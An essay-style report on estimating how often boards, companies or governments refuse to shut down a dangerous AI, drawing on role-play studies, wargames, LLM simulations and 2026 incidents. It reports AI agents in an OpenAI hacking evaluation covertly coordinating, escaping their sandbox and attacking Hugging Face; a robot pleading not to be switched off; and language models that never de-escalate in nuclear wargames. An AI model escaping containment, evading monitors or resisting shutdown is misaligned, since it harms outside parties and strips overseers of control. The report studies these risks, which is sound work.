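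Acting out the roles seems to be essential to forecasting accurately. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2009) asked people to think through the roles without playing them. Students got 33% of their forecasts right and naval postgraduates 31%, barely better than guessing, whereas groups who acted out the roles got 60%. A survey that asks respondents to imagine being the chief executive of an AI company is therefore a poor substitute for having them act out the role with others playing the board. In *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green reports that experts relying on unaided judgement did little better than novices, and that the more experienced experts did no better than the others. This is a reason to be wary of expert panels on refusal, although a structured procedure might have improved the forecasts.

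The role-playing results also warrant some caution. Their best-known defence, Armstrong's *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (2002), answers objections about student players and about participants who try to please the researcher. But Armstrong is hardly neutral, since he and his colleagues had collected much of the data. He also expected reviewers to reject Green's paper, so he arranged for the journal to accept it as long as Green responded reasonably to their concerns. A replication by researchers with no stake in the method would be more useful than another defence.

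Each real dispute happened only once, which is a harder problem for estimating a refusal probability. In the nurses' dispute, 82% of the groups reached the same settlement as the real parties. The real chance of that settlement might have been 60% or 99%, and a single outcome can't distinguish between them. When Green combined the groups' decisions for each dispute, the combined forecast was right in seven of the eight, so role-playing seems fairly good at identifying the most likely decision. It would take dozens of real cases to learn whether 40% of groups refusing a halt means a 40% chance of refusal.

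An outcome that only a minority of role-playing groups reach can still be informative. Armstrong describes a negotiation over journal royalties between a forecasting institute and its publisher. Unaided judges gave a 12% chance that the talks would end with the contract cancelled, while role-playing gave 42%. The parties did cancel it. Both methods made an agreement the most likely outcome, but only the role-playing result would have given the institute much reason to prepare for a cancellation.

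### The board that kept selling a drug

One of Green's original six cases is much closer to a shutdown decision than a pay dispute is. In 1969, the American drug company Upjohn was selling a profitable antibiotic called Panalba. For *Social Irresponsibility in Management*, Armstrong (1977) turned the company's decision about what to do with the drug into a role-play. Seven players act as Upjohn's board and have 45 minutes to decide. They read that scientists blame the drug for 14 to 22 avoidable deaths a year, that competitors sell equally good substitutes at about the same price, and that an impartial panel has unanimously recommended a ban. The regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), plans to impose one.

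The board can recall the drug at once, stop making it but sell the remaining stock, stop promoting it, keep selling it until the ban, or keep selling it and fight the ban with legal and political pressure. A recall is a feasible way to halt sales, and the panel's finding is a clear trigger for one. None of the 57 groups in the standard version recalled the drug, and 79% chose to fight the ban, as the real Upjohn had done.

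In the terms used for AI shutdowns, the refusal rate was 100% if partial halts count as refusals. If they count as compliance, the rate was between 79% and 100%, because Armstrong reported the three middle options together and only two of them are partial halts. These rates are for refusing to withdraw a drug, so they can't be applied to an AI system, but they show that groups of ordinary people can refuse a halt almost every time, even when the warning is about as clear as it could be.

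Armstrong also described the case to 71 faculty members, managers and students in a questionnaire. 97% called Upjohn's decision irresponsible, and only 2% said they would have made it themselves as chairman. He cites a similar contrast from a hospital experiment, in which an unknown doctor telephoned nurses and ordered twice the dose listed on the box of an unauthorised medicine, which was really a placebo. Of the 22 nurses called, 95% complied, but 94% of 33 other nurses and nursing students who were given a description of the situation said they would not comply.

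The drug role-play may have been accurate partly because of its script. Armstrong (1980) reprints the role sheets in *The Case of the Detrimental Drug*. The president's sheet states that a judge he knows personally would be willing to block the FDA with an injunction, and that the company's lobbyist could try to have the agency overruled. Upjohn did use the courts and political pressure, so groups that chose to fight were partly following a plan the researcher had given them.

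But the script can't be the whole explanation. In other versions of the game, the president had the same sheet, but the board either had a resolution to consider everyone with a stake in the company or included representatives of customers, employees and other groups. These boards also saw estimates of what each option would cost customers and employees. Only 22% of these 116 groups chose to fight the ban. Showing the estimates to a standard board without changing its role made no significant difference, so players apparently had to know about the harm and see it as their responsibility.

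Even in these versions, only 21% of the groups recalled the drug. Most of the others chose a middle option. A company that gives its directors wider duties might therefore see far fewer outright refusals but still many partial halts.

The real directors may also have had different reasons from the players. In 1979, Upjohn still maintained that the FDA had been wrong, pointed out that about thirty countries approved the drug, and said it would fight the agency again. The players, however, read a description in which impartial experts agreed on the danger. A role-play that reproduces a decision but not the reasons for it may fail to predict what happens when the evidence changes.

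Panalba is also an exception to the pattern in Green's results. Game theorists predicted the real decision 84% of the time, compared with 76% for role-players and 34% for unaided judges. Armstrong excluded the case from a later comparison because nobody plays an opponent. Many decisions about AI shutdowns would also be argued within a board, without its rivals present. In such cases, assuming that directors will protect the company may predict the decision about as well as an elaborate role-play.

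### Nuclear wargames and random assignment

Some nuclear wargames are among the very few games that have put senior officials in charge of decisions as grave as shutting down a dangerous AI. In 2018, the political scientist Reid Pauly published a study of the records of such games and found that the American officials, officers and strategists who played them were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons in simulated crises. Real leaders have also refrained from using them since 1945, so simulated and real choices broadly agree.

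Leaders' reluctance to take drastic steps can prevent a nuclear strike, but it could also lead them to refuse an AI shutdown. The drastic step in an AI crisis may be to close the data centres, and a leader who holds back leaves the system running.

Pauly's records come from games with different scenarios, players and rules, so it is hard to tell what caused the restraint. Jacquelyn Schneider and her colleagues designed the International Crisis Wargame to separate such causes. Its 580 players formed teams, each acting as the cabinet of a country in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. Some teams learned that they had a cyber weapon that worked against the rival's nuclear command system, some that their own system was vulnerable, some both and some neither. Vulnerable teams did not rush to use their nuclear weapons first. The cyber weapon was more worrying, because it made teams more willing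 to attack the rival's nuclear forces.

If researchers assign teams to conditions at random, the teams will on average be alike in everything else, including how seriously they take the game. A difference between conditions that is too large to be luck must come from the conditions themselves. The measured difference can be right even when the overall refusal rate is badly wrong. Suppose that real boards would refuse a halt 60% of the time with a rival close behind and 40% of the time without one, and that players refuse 30 percentage points less often than real boards in both situations. Players would then refuse 30% and 10% of the time, which is far too low in both cases, but the 20-point difference would be correct.

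The errors cancel only if they are the same size in both conditions. A rival may be less frightening in a game than in a real boardroom where everyone owns shares. Suppose players refuse a shutdown 20% of the time with a rival and 10% without one, but the true difference is 20 percentage points. The game would then show only half of the rival's effect. It would still get the direction right, which is often the most one can expect from such an experiment.

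Random assignment also requires many groups. Reliably detecting a difference between refusal rates of 40% and 60% takes about 95 groups in each condition, which for boards of seven means more than 1,300 people across two conditions. For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 107 national security experts, a large sample for this kind of work, but they formed only 21 teams. The researchers randomly varied the accuracy of an AI-enabled weapon and how well its crew was trained, which left about five teams for each of the four combinations. The experts seemed to respond to the weapon's accuracy, but the researchers couldn't rule out chance.

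It would be much easier to find enough players if students could replace officials. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer examined experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens. The two groups mostly responded similarly to the experimental conditions, and some of the gaps between them came from demographic differences such as age and education. The drug role-play had a similar result. Groups from advanced management courses, mostly over 30, fought the ban 73% of the time and younger groups 81%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

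Students are therefore probably good enough for learning whether a rival's lead or the wording of a warning makes refusal more likely. They are less suitable for estimating how often officials would refuse, because two groups can respond equally to a change while starting from very different rates. Most students have also never had to explain a decision to shareholders or a parliamentary committee. A sensible compromise would be to run most games with students and repeat one or two conditions with officials to measure the difference in refusal rates.

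### Switching off a robot that objects

Unlike these players, the 85 participants in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching …* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) had a real machine in front of them, a small humanoid robot with a working off button. Nearly all the participants were students. Each spent about ten minutes planning a week with the robot and answering its questions, supposedly to test a new algorithm. A voice over a loudspeaker then said that saving the data might take a while and that they could switch the robot off if they liked.

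The robot then pleaded with about half the participants, saying it was scared of not waking up again. Of these 43 people, 13 (30%) left it on. When the robot stayed silent, only one of 42 did. Given the small sample, the underlying rate among people who heard the plea could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 45%, but chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between the two groups.

People who switched off a pleading robot hesitated for an average of 10 seconds, compared with about 5 seconds for a silent one. They hesitated longest, at 14 seconds, when the robot had been businesslike until it pleaded. The researchers suggest that the sudden emotion clashed with the impression people had formed. The robot's earlier manner, chatty or businesslike, did not significantly affect whether people left it on.

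These decisions were real, since nobody was playing a role and the robot stayed on or went off. But they differ from refusals to shut down a dangerous AI, because the participants had no warning that the robot was dangerous and no particular reason to switch it off. Some left it on out of compassion or because it had said it didn't want to be switched off. Others were curious about what it would do next, or worried about doing something wrong. Even a slight reason to switch it off might have outweighed these motives.

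The wording of the instruction probably matters too, because people seem to spare a machine more readily when the decision is left to them. Horstmann and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people were given orders rather than a choice. Everyone told to destroy a small robot with a hammer did so, and in a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience study, every participant followed instructions to give a robot what appeared to be the maximum electric shock. This pattern suggests that a board with discretion over a shutdown would refuse more often than one with a legal duty to carry it out, although an engineer in a laboratory faces much simpler pressures than a director.

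Designers could influence such decisions without meaning to. *It was Tragic* (2025), a study of the effects of a robot's shutdown, notes that designers rarely consider what happens when someone turns off their robot. An AI system could also object with stronger arguments than the robot's fear of the dark, for example by telling the board that a halt would cut off a hospital. The robot experiment doesn't test how people respond to such arguments, but its design would be easy to adapt. Researchers could tell a randomly chosen half of the participants that the robot has been recording them without permission, and see how many still leave it on when it pleads.

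### Language models as players

Language models could supply the hundreds of groups that random assignment needs, at very little cost. Lamparth and colleagues ran their game with experts and also had two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, simulate teams of experts playing it. The players advise the American president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. They first set rules for using the AI weapon, then learn that it has killed Chinese militia members and have to choose what to do next.

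GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4, the more capable model, did so for only 8, so greater capability didn't make the simulation more like the experts. These matches are weaker evidence of similarity than they seem, because the researchers counted an action as a match if they found no statistically significant difference in how often the model and the experts chose it. With only 21 human teams, a fairly large difference could go undetected.

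The simulated discussions were a bigger failure. The players made short statements and almost never disagreed, even when the researchers told the models that the players had to argue their way to agreement. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their decisions. A simulated board like this would be useless for studying refusal, which may depend on whether one worried director can persuade the others.

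These models are now several generations old, so their particular failures are mostly of historical interest. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports a tournament between three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose an announcement and an action, which could differ. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

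The models reasoned at length about deception and credibility, but none ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. At most, they reduced the level of violence. Payne also found that the taboo against nuclear weapons didn't stop them from escalating, whereas Pauly's human players were much more reluctant. But the scenarios were different, and Payne's tournament had no human players, so it can't show how people would have behaved in the same crises.

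The models never backed down in 329 turns, which would put the true rate below about 1% per turn if every turn were independent. But the turns come from 21 games between three models, and a model that has just threatened its opponent is likely to keep going. The estimate also applies only to these models with these instructions. Small changes to the scenario had large effects. Adding a deadline lowered Claude's win rate from 100% to a third and raised GPT-5.2's from zero to 75%. Estimates of refusal made with models could likewise vary widely depending on the model and on whether the warning came with a 72-hour limit.

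Running the model more times doesn't remove its bias. Suppose that human boards would refuse a halt 50% of the time and a model refuses 20% of the time. After 100 runs, the typical error of the model's estimate, combining bias with chance, is √(0.30² + 0.04²), or 30.3 percentage points. After 10,000 runs, it is 30.0. The margin of error around the 20% shrinks from 8 points to less than 1, so the estimate looks much more reliable although its typical error has barely changed. An estimate from 20 human groups whose underlying refusal rate is off by 10 points would have a typical error of about 15 points.

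Cheap runs with AI models are still useful for preparing a game. A designer can discover that a role sheet leaves players almost no choice, or that players overlook the off switch, before asking a dozen officials for two hours of their time. Payne argues that simulations with AI are a powerful tool only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. To do this for refusal, researchers would run the same game with people and with models under several conditions, adjust the models using the human results from some of those conditions, and check whether the models predict the human results in the rest.

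### Which way the bias runs

Surveys probably make refusal look too rare. In the drug case, 2% of respondents said they would fight the ban, while 79% of the groups in the role-play did. People prefer to think they would do the right thing, and survey respondents don't have to argue with six other directors. The bias isn't universal, though. Armstrong cites a national survey about the My Lai massacre in which 51% of Americans said they would follow an order to shoot the inhabitants of a Vietnamese village, including old people and children. Respondents may admit to terrible choices if somebody else would take responsibility for them.

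A wargame could understate or overstate the probability of refusal, because the company that players would close and the people they would endanger by refusing are both fictional, and one may feel less real than the other. Suppose a halt would prevent 15 units of expected harm but cause 20 units of loss, so a real board that weighed them accurately would refuse. Players who feel half of the harm but only a quarter of the loss weigh 7.5 against 5 and order the halt. Now suppose the halt would prevent 30 units of harm for the same loss, so the real board would order it. Players who feel a quarter of the harm and half of the loss weigh 7.5 against 10 and refuse. If players felt harm and loss equally weakly, they would make the same decision as the real board in both cases.

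The existing AI games probably err in different directions. RAND's Robot Insurgency should produce too many halts, because the danger is obvious and there are no real bankers to object. The last turn of Intelligence Rising should produce too few, because the catastrophe happens in a future that nobody has to play. Averaging the two games might not remove the bias, because the errors may differ in size.

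The drug role-play complicates this a little, since most groups protected the profits even though neither the profits nor the deaths were real. Having a job title and a few colleagues was apparently enough to make them do so. Players who act as a company's directors may therefore need less encouragement to refuse a shutdown than one would think, and paying them might not change their choices much.

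Researchers could test whether real stakes change players' choices by tying payments to the outcome of the game. Some boards, chosen at random, would receive a bonus for keeping their company's lead, others would lose money if the AI caused a disaster, and the rest would play for nothing. If the refusal rate hardly changed as the sums grew, the lack of real stakes would be less of a worry, at least up to the amounts a university can afford. An even simpler test would be to describe the pleading robot from the robot experiment to a new group of students and ask whether they would leave it on. If far fewer said yes than the 30% who left it on in the original experiment, the gap would directly measure hypothetical bias in decisions about an off switch.

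## Real decisions to halt or keep running

Decisions about real AI systems don't suffer from hypothetical bias, because the people who make them have customers, jobs and reputations to lose. But the record of these decisions is short, and the organisations that made them wrote much of it. Even so, at least eight decisions from 2026 have enough published detail to score as halted, partly halted, delayed or declined.

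| Date in 2026 | Who decided | Warning | Target | Outcome | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 20 April | Waymo's safety committee | Driverless cars passed closure signs in Phoenix six times | Freeway driving | Restricted until Waymo improved its handling of closures | Partly halted |
| 19 May | Waymo's safety committee | Seven cars entered freeway construction zones | Freeway driving | Off for at least 37 days | Halted |
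| 12 June | US Commerce Department | A reported way around a model's safeguards | Foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models | Off for all customers for 19 days | Halted |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | AI agents were scanning the internal network | One cybersecurity evaluation | Kept running | Declined |
| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Agents had taken over an internal server | Cybersecurity evaluations | Off for about two days | Halted |
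| 19–25 July | OpenAI | Agents had attacked OpenAI and another company | The evaluation, then the model | Off permanently | Halted |
| 5–11 November | Waymo | Three cars entered a closed section of freeway | Freeway driving | Apparently kept running until the state stepped in | Delayed |
| 11 November | California's Department of Motor Vehicles | The same incident and one involving police | Freeway driving in California | Off, with no date set for its return | Halted |

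### The evaluation OpenAI left running

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, an evaluation that asked them to exploit flaws in software. The models worked as agents on isolated computers without open internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents began leaving each other notes on Artifactory, an internal server for software packages, and found flaws in it that let them reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they expected to find answers to their tasks there.

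OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that an internal team noticed the agents' message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. The staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. They advised that there was no need to stop the run.

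This is the clearest refusal in the table. The staff had a warning and could presumably have stopped the run, since OpenAI stopped the same evaluation three weeks later. But the warning was weak, because the evaluation was supposed to involve hacking and a network scan may have looked like an agent doing its job in an odd way. The agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before, but responders didn't discover this until 5 July.

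A halt on 27 June would probably have done little more than delay a test result. The main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. So even without close competition or a lot of money at stake, people may leave a system running because they think they can deal with the warning later.

The agents' activity eventually crashed Artifactory. On 5 July responders found the takeover, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The table counts this as a halt, although the crash may have interrupted the evaluations anyway. OpenAI restarted the evaluations on 7 July after closing the security holes it knew about, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day. The leaders handling the incident did not yet understand that the agents had been working together. The restart mattered more than the halt, so a forecast about a halt should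 specify how long the system must stay off.

According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening, so it didn't refuse a shutdown then. After a new alert on 19 July, responders stopped the evaluation, and a day later they connected the agents to the break-in. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype. Four days later it found and shut down another version from the same family of models. OpenAI had overlooked that version, so the halt doesn't count as partial.

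Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later told reporters that the company had permanently deactivated the model, according to notes reproduced in thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. The response also delayed training runs for OpenAI's most advanced models. This shows some willingness to accept setbacks, but shutting down a prototype that only a few employees used is much easier than shutting down a product the company relies on for revenue.

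OpenAI has since adopted a rule that staff should pause an activity if a monitor alerts them and they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds. In June, somebody had to make the case for stopping. Pausing is now the default, which should make delays in stopping rarer, though nobody knows whether staff would follow the rule if it meant interrupting an expensive training run.

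The account of the June decision comes only from OpenAI and doesn't include the staff's reasons. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices, but that work concentrated on the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside the investigators' remit.

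### Halts that a government ordered

Anthropic had much less choice. At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, it received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. A US official confirmed the letter's source to Bloomberg Government (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

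By Anthropic's account, the evidence behind the government's directive was thin. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a technique for getting around Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The government may have known more, but its letter gave no details of its concern.

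Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, although it argued that such a finding shouldn't lead to the recall of a product available to hundreds of millions of people. The government lifted the order on 30 June after the company added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, and customers regained access the next day.

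If the government had only asked for a withdrawal, Anthropic would presumably have refused. So the same people with the same evidence can count as halting or refusing, depending on whether the request is legally binding. The officials were also in an easier position than the European cabinets in RAND's exercise, which had publicly backed the company they might have to act against. Most of the burden of the June order fell on Anthropic and its customers.

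Waymo has halted operations both voluntarily and under compulsion. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, the company restricted freeway driving the day after seven of its cars had entered construction zones in the San Francisco Bay Area. It updated the software and began to resume freeway trips on 25 June. Freeway trips in the Bay Area did not resume until about the end of July, according to Barmann (2026), *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*.

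On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered another closed section of freeway, and the next day one tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. This time Waymo seems to have kept its freeway service running until California restricted it on 11 November, calling it "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then also stopped freeway rides in other places, which the order did not require, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

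Waymo's conduct in those six days counts as a refusal under a one-day deadline, which is based on the company's own response in May, but not under a one-week deadline. There are some innocent explanations for the slower response. Fewer cars were involved, nobody was hurt, and Waymo regarded the episodes as largely isolated. It had also recently updated its software to fix this problem, so it had reason to believe the fix worked.

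Both companies kept most of their business during these halts. Waymo's cars continued to carry passengers on city streets, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. A board that had to switch off its only competitive product would face a much harder decision.

### Promises to pause

Companies have also said in advance when they would stop. In 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do,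 and states that the company "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures alone.

Its main reason is that stopping alone might make the world less safe. If one developer paused and the others didn't, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic's (2026) announcement of the change adds that its models had come close to some of the policy's thresholds, and that nobody could establish whether they had crossed them. The company also found little political support for regulation, and thought that a single company might be unable to meet some of the later requirements. One executive argued that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

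In terms of the earlier arithmetic on the vote in *AI 2027*, Anthropic's argument implies that q (the chance of a takeover by somebody else's AI if the company stops alone) could be larger than p (the chance of one if it carries on). If p is 0.30, q is 0.35 and a takeover does 100 units of harm, stopping alone adds 5 units of expected harm. A company that believes this would refuse to stop alone even if it lost nothing by giving up its lead.

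The case for continuing depends mainly on whether the company's presence at the frontier makes other developers' AI safer. That is hard to verify, and a company that wants to continue has an interest in believing it. Every leading developer can make the same argument about its rivals, and if they all act on it, none of them will stop. Anthropic retained some commitments that apply if it can be confident its competitors are taking the same measures, which suggests that a verified agreement would make refusing a shutdown less likely.

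In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word with this change, and that some now consider all such promises by AI labs worthless. thezvi also asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't. In Anthropic's defence, it had not yet faced the choice of pausing alone while others raced ahead, so it had no feasible halt to refuse. But a promise to pause is only useful once pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before that happened.

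Forecasters should therefore allow for the chance that a promise won't last. Suppose a company has a 20% chance of refusing a halt if its promise is still in force and a 60% chance otherwise. If it is equally likely to keep or drop the promise before a warning arrives, the probability of refusal is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 40%. Voluntary policies can change quickly. For example, Anthropic lists three further versions of its policy between the February change and the end of May.

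### The AI Kill Switch Act

A law is harder to rewrite than a company policy. US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. In August, Lieu was still urging Congress to pass it by the end of the year, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

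The bill would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. It covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

The Department of Homeland Security could then order a proportionate response, including a shutdown, if it determined that a model had, for example, sabotaged a shutdown instruction, hidden its actions from a monitor or unintentionally killed at least ten people. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. These rules would make it hard for a company to delay a shutdown by appealing.

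The bill is mostly about capability and authority. It affects companies' willingness to shut down a model mainly through fines of up to $20 million for each day they disobey an order, which is the average daily revenue of a company with $7.3 billion in annual revenue. A much larger company might prefer to pay, and thezvi thinks the threat of a court order would matter more than the fine. The bill does even less to affect the government's willingness, because the department "may" order a shutdown but doesn't have to. Giving officials this power could even increase the number of recorded refusals, since a government can't refuse a feasible halt unless it has authority over the model.

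The fictional board from the start of this report has only a long weekend to decide, so the timing would not help it. The company could wait until long after that deadline to report the incident. The department would also have to determine that an incident had occurred, which would be difficult with inconclusive evidence.

The bill also might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, the incident that made it seem urgent, because it excludes incidents that happen in structured testing and the attack began in an evaluation. Lawyers could dispute whether that exclusion still applies once agents break into another company. The bill covers only companies that offer their technology to others, so a developer that kept all its models in house would be exempt.

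### Warnings in other industries

In industries older than AI, some of the worst decisions to ignore warnings led to thorough official inquiries. On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, recommended waiting because cold weather might stop the rockets' rubber seals from working. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it after discussing it among themselves. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

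The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, concluded that Thiokol's management had overruled its engineers "in order to accommodate a major customer". Robert Lund, the company's vice-president for engineering, testified that he and his colleagues had ended up trying to prove that the booster wouldn't work, and couldn't. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is meant to put the burden of proof on those who want to continue.

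The commission also found that the officials who had the final say over the launch had not heard about the engineers' recommendation. Similarly, at OpenAI, the on-call staff knew about the agents' message board but the leaders of the incident response did not. In both cases, people lower down decided not to halt. An estimate of how often boards or ministers refuse a halt would miss these refusals, because the warning never reaches the boards or ministers.

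The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had months to decide whether to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. In October 2018, one of these airliners crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people, after an automatic system had repeatedly pushed its nose down. Instead of grounding the fleet, the FAA sent pilots emergency instructions and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In December, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the system. A second plane crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the fleet three days later, after many other countries had already done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

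In 2020, a House of Representatives committee blamed pressure to compete with Airbus, mistaken assumptions about how pilots would react, and Boeing's habit of withholding important information. It also criticised the FAA for relying too heavily on Boeing's own employees for oversight. The prospect of new software probably made it easier to keep the plane flying, since the FAA could see itself as managing the danger until the fix was ready.

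The FAA had acted very differently in January 2013, when batteries overheated on two Boeing 787s. Nobody died, but it grounded the plane for about three months, so it didn't always wait for a second disaster. Only about 50 787s were in service worldwide, which made the halt far cheaper than grounding the 737 MAX would have been. Two cases are too few to tell how much the cost mattered.

Some of the motives for continuing in these cases resemble those in an AI shutdown, but the choices were different. NASA could have launched on a warmer day without losing anything to a rival. Boeing did have a rival, but the most it stood to lose was orders and money, whereas an AI company may believe that falling behind means losing control of the future. Engineers could also test a seal or a flight computer without worrying that it was trying to mislead them. A dangerous AI could do much more harm, which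 might make a board more cautious, but directors may also find it harder to believe in a disaster that has never happened. Inquiries into older accidents are therefore more useful for identifying reasons to refuse than for estimating how often people would refuse.

### What the record leaves out

The Challenger engineers' data also shows the danger of looking only at failures. Before the launch, people compared only the flights with damaged seals, and the damage seemed to have little to do with temperature. The Rogers Commission added the flights without damage and found that seals had been damaged on only 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all 4 of the colder ones. Studying only disasters that followed ignored warnings repeats this mistake, because it leaves out the times when people stopped, or carried on without a disaster.

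Halts that draw little attention are easily missed or forgotten. Waymo's restrictions in April appear in a chronology the company filed because of a later recall. Few people remember that NASA had already postponed Challenger's launch four times that week, partly because of the weather. Refusals to halt can also stay out of public view. If the agents at OpenAI had never reached Hugging Face, the advice of 27 June would probably have stayed in an internal log.

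The missing cases can therefore bias the rate in either direction. Suppose organisations receive 100 warnings and refuse to stop in 40 cases, so the true refusal rate is 40%. Four of the refusals end in disaster and lead to inquiries, while 30 of the 60 halts affect customers and make the news. Someone who reads only the inquiries would find a refusal rate of 100%, but adding the news reports would lower it to 12% (4 refusals in 34 cases).

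Hindsight causes a different problem. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure nineteenth-century war and told some of them how it had ended. Judging from the earlier facts alone, those who had been told rated that outcome as more likely than those who hadn't. OpenAI now acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. A reader who knows about the attack will find the June alarm clearer than it seemed to the people on call, who may have dealt with many other alarms. To score such cases fairly, coders should see only what the decision-makers knew at the time.

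Even if everyone agrees on how to code each decision, the refusal rate depends on which cases they include. Two of the eight AI decisions in the table are refusals, so including them all gives a rate of 25%, or 38% if the partial halt also counts. Another rule is to include only cases that ended in serious harm to others and score the first decision in each. That leaves OpenAI's decision of 27 June, Challenger and the 737 MAX, all of which are refusals, so the rate is 100%. It is higher mostly because this rule selects cases where somebody had failed to stop.

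The first rule is better, but its 25% is still very uncertain. Even if the eight decisions were independent, a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 65% could have produced that figure by chance. They aren't independent, since OpenAI and Waymo made three each. Counting only the first decision in each of the four crises (Waymo's in spring and November, Anthropic's and OpenAI's) would give 2 in 4, or 50%.

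A forecaster should choose the rule before looking at the results and include the cases that most resemble the decision in question. For the board with a rival two months behind, those would be cases in which a company decided, without a government order, whether to stop its most valuable AI system while a competitor was catching up. None of the eight decisions is like that.

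## From the evidence to a probability, with worked numbers

An estimate of the probability that a particular board would refuse an AI shutdown has to combine results from a few games, some expert opinion and a guess about how games differ from real decisions. This section uses invented data to show how to combine them and how much each step can change the estimate.

A university team turns the meeting about the altered logs into a game. Twelve people play the board, which has to decide by Monday whether to stop every copy of the model while a rival is two months behind. In all four pilot games, the board orders the halt. The team then runs sixteen more games, and the board refuses in four of them, making 4 refusals in 20 games. The team also asks three experts how likely a real board in this position would be to refuse. They answer 2%, 20% and 60%.

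### Four games without a refusal

After the pilot, the observed refusal rate is zero, but four games can't show that boards never refuse. A Bayesian estimate combines the results with a prior, which describes what the team believed before the first game. A uniform prior treats every refusal rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After n games with k refusals, it gives an estimate of

(k + 1) / (n + 2),

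which is 1/6, or 17%, for the pilot. With the same prior, the probability that the true rate is above r is (1 − r)⁵, which falls to 5% when r is about 0.45. The 95% upper bound is therefore 45%. The earlier calculation for four halts in a row gave 53% because it used no prior.

Other priors are just as defensible. The team could start from the four AI crises of 2026, in two of which the first decision was a refusal, and count each crisis as one game. It could also use the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice that gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%.

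| Prior | Estimate after 0 refusals in 4 games | 95% upper bound | Estimate after 4 refusals in 20 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys | 10% | 36% | 21% |
| Uniform | 17% | 45% | 23% |
| Two refusals in four crises | 25% | 52% | 25% |

After four games, the highest estimate is two and a half times the lowest. After twenty, the estimates are nearly equal, although the range of plausible rates is still wide (8% to 42% with the uniform prior). If boards refuse in 20% of games, a four-game pilot will still produce four halts, as this one did, 41% of the time.

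These formulas assume that every game repeats the same experiment, but RAND's four runs of Robot Insurgency didn't quite do that. An article in Lawfare argues that traditional seminar-style wargames don't follow the scientific method, so a single one can help people explore a problem but can't support general conclusions.

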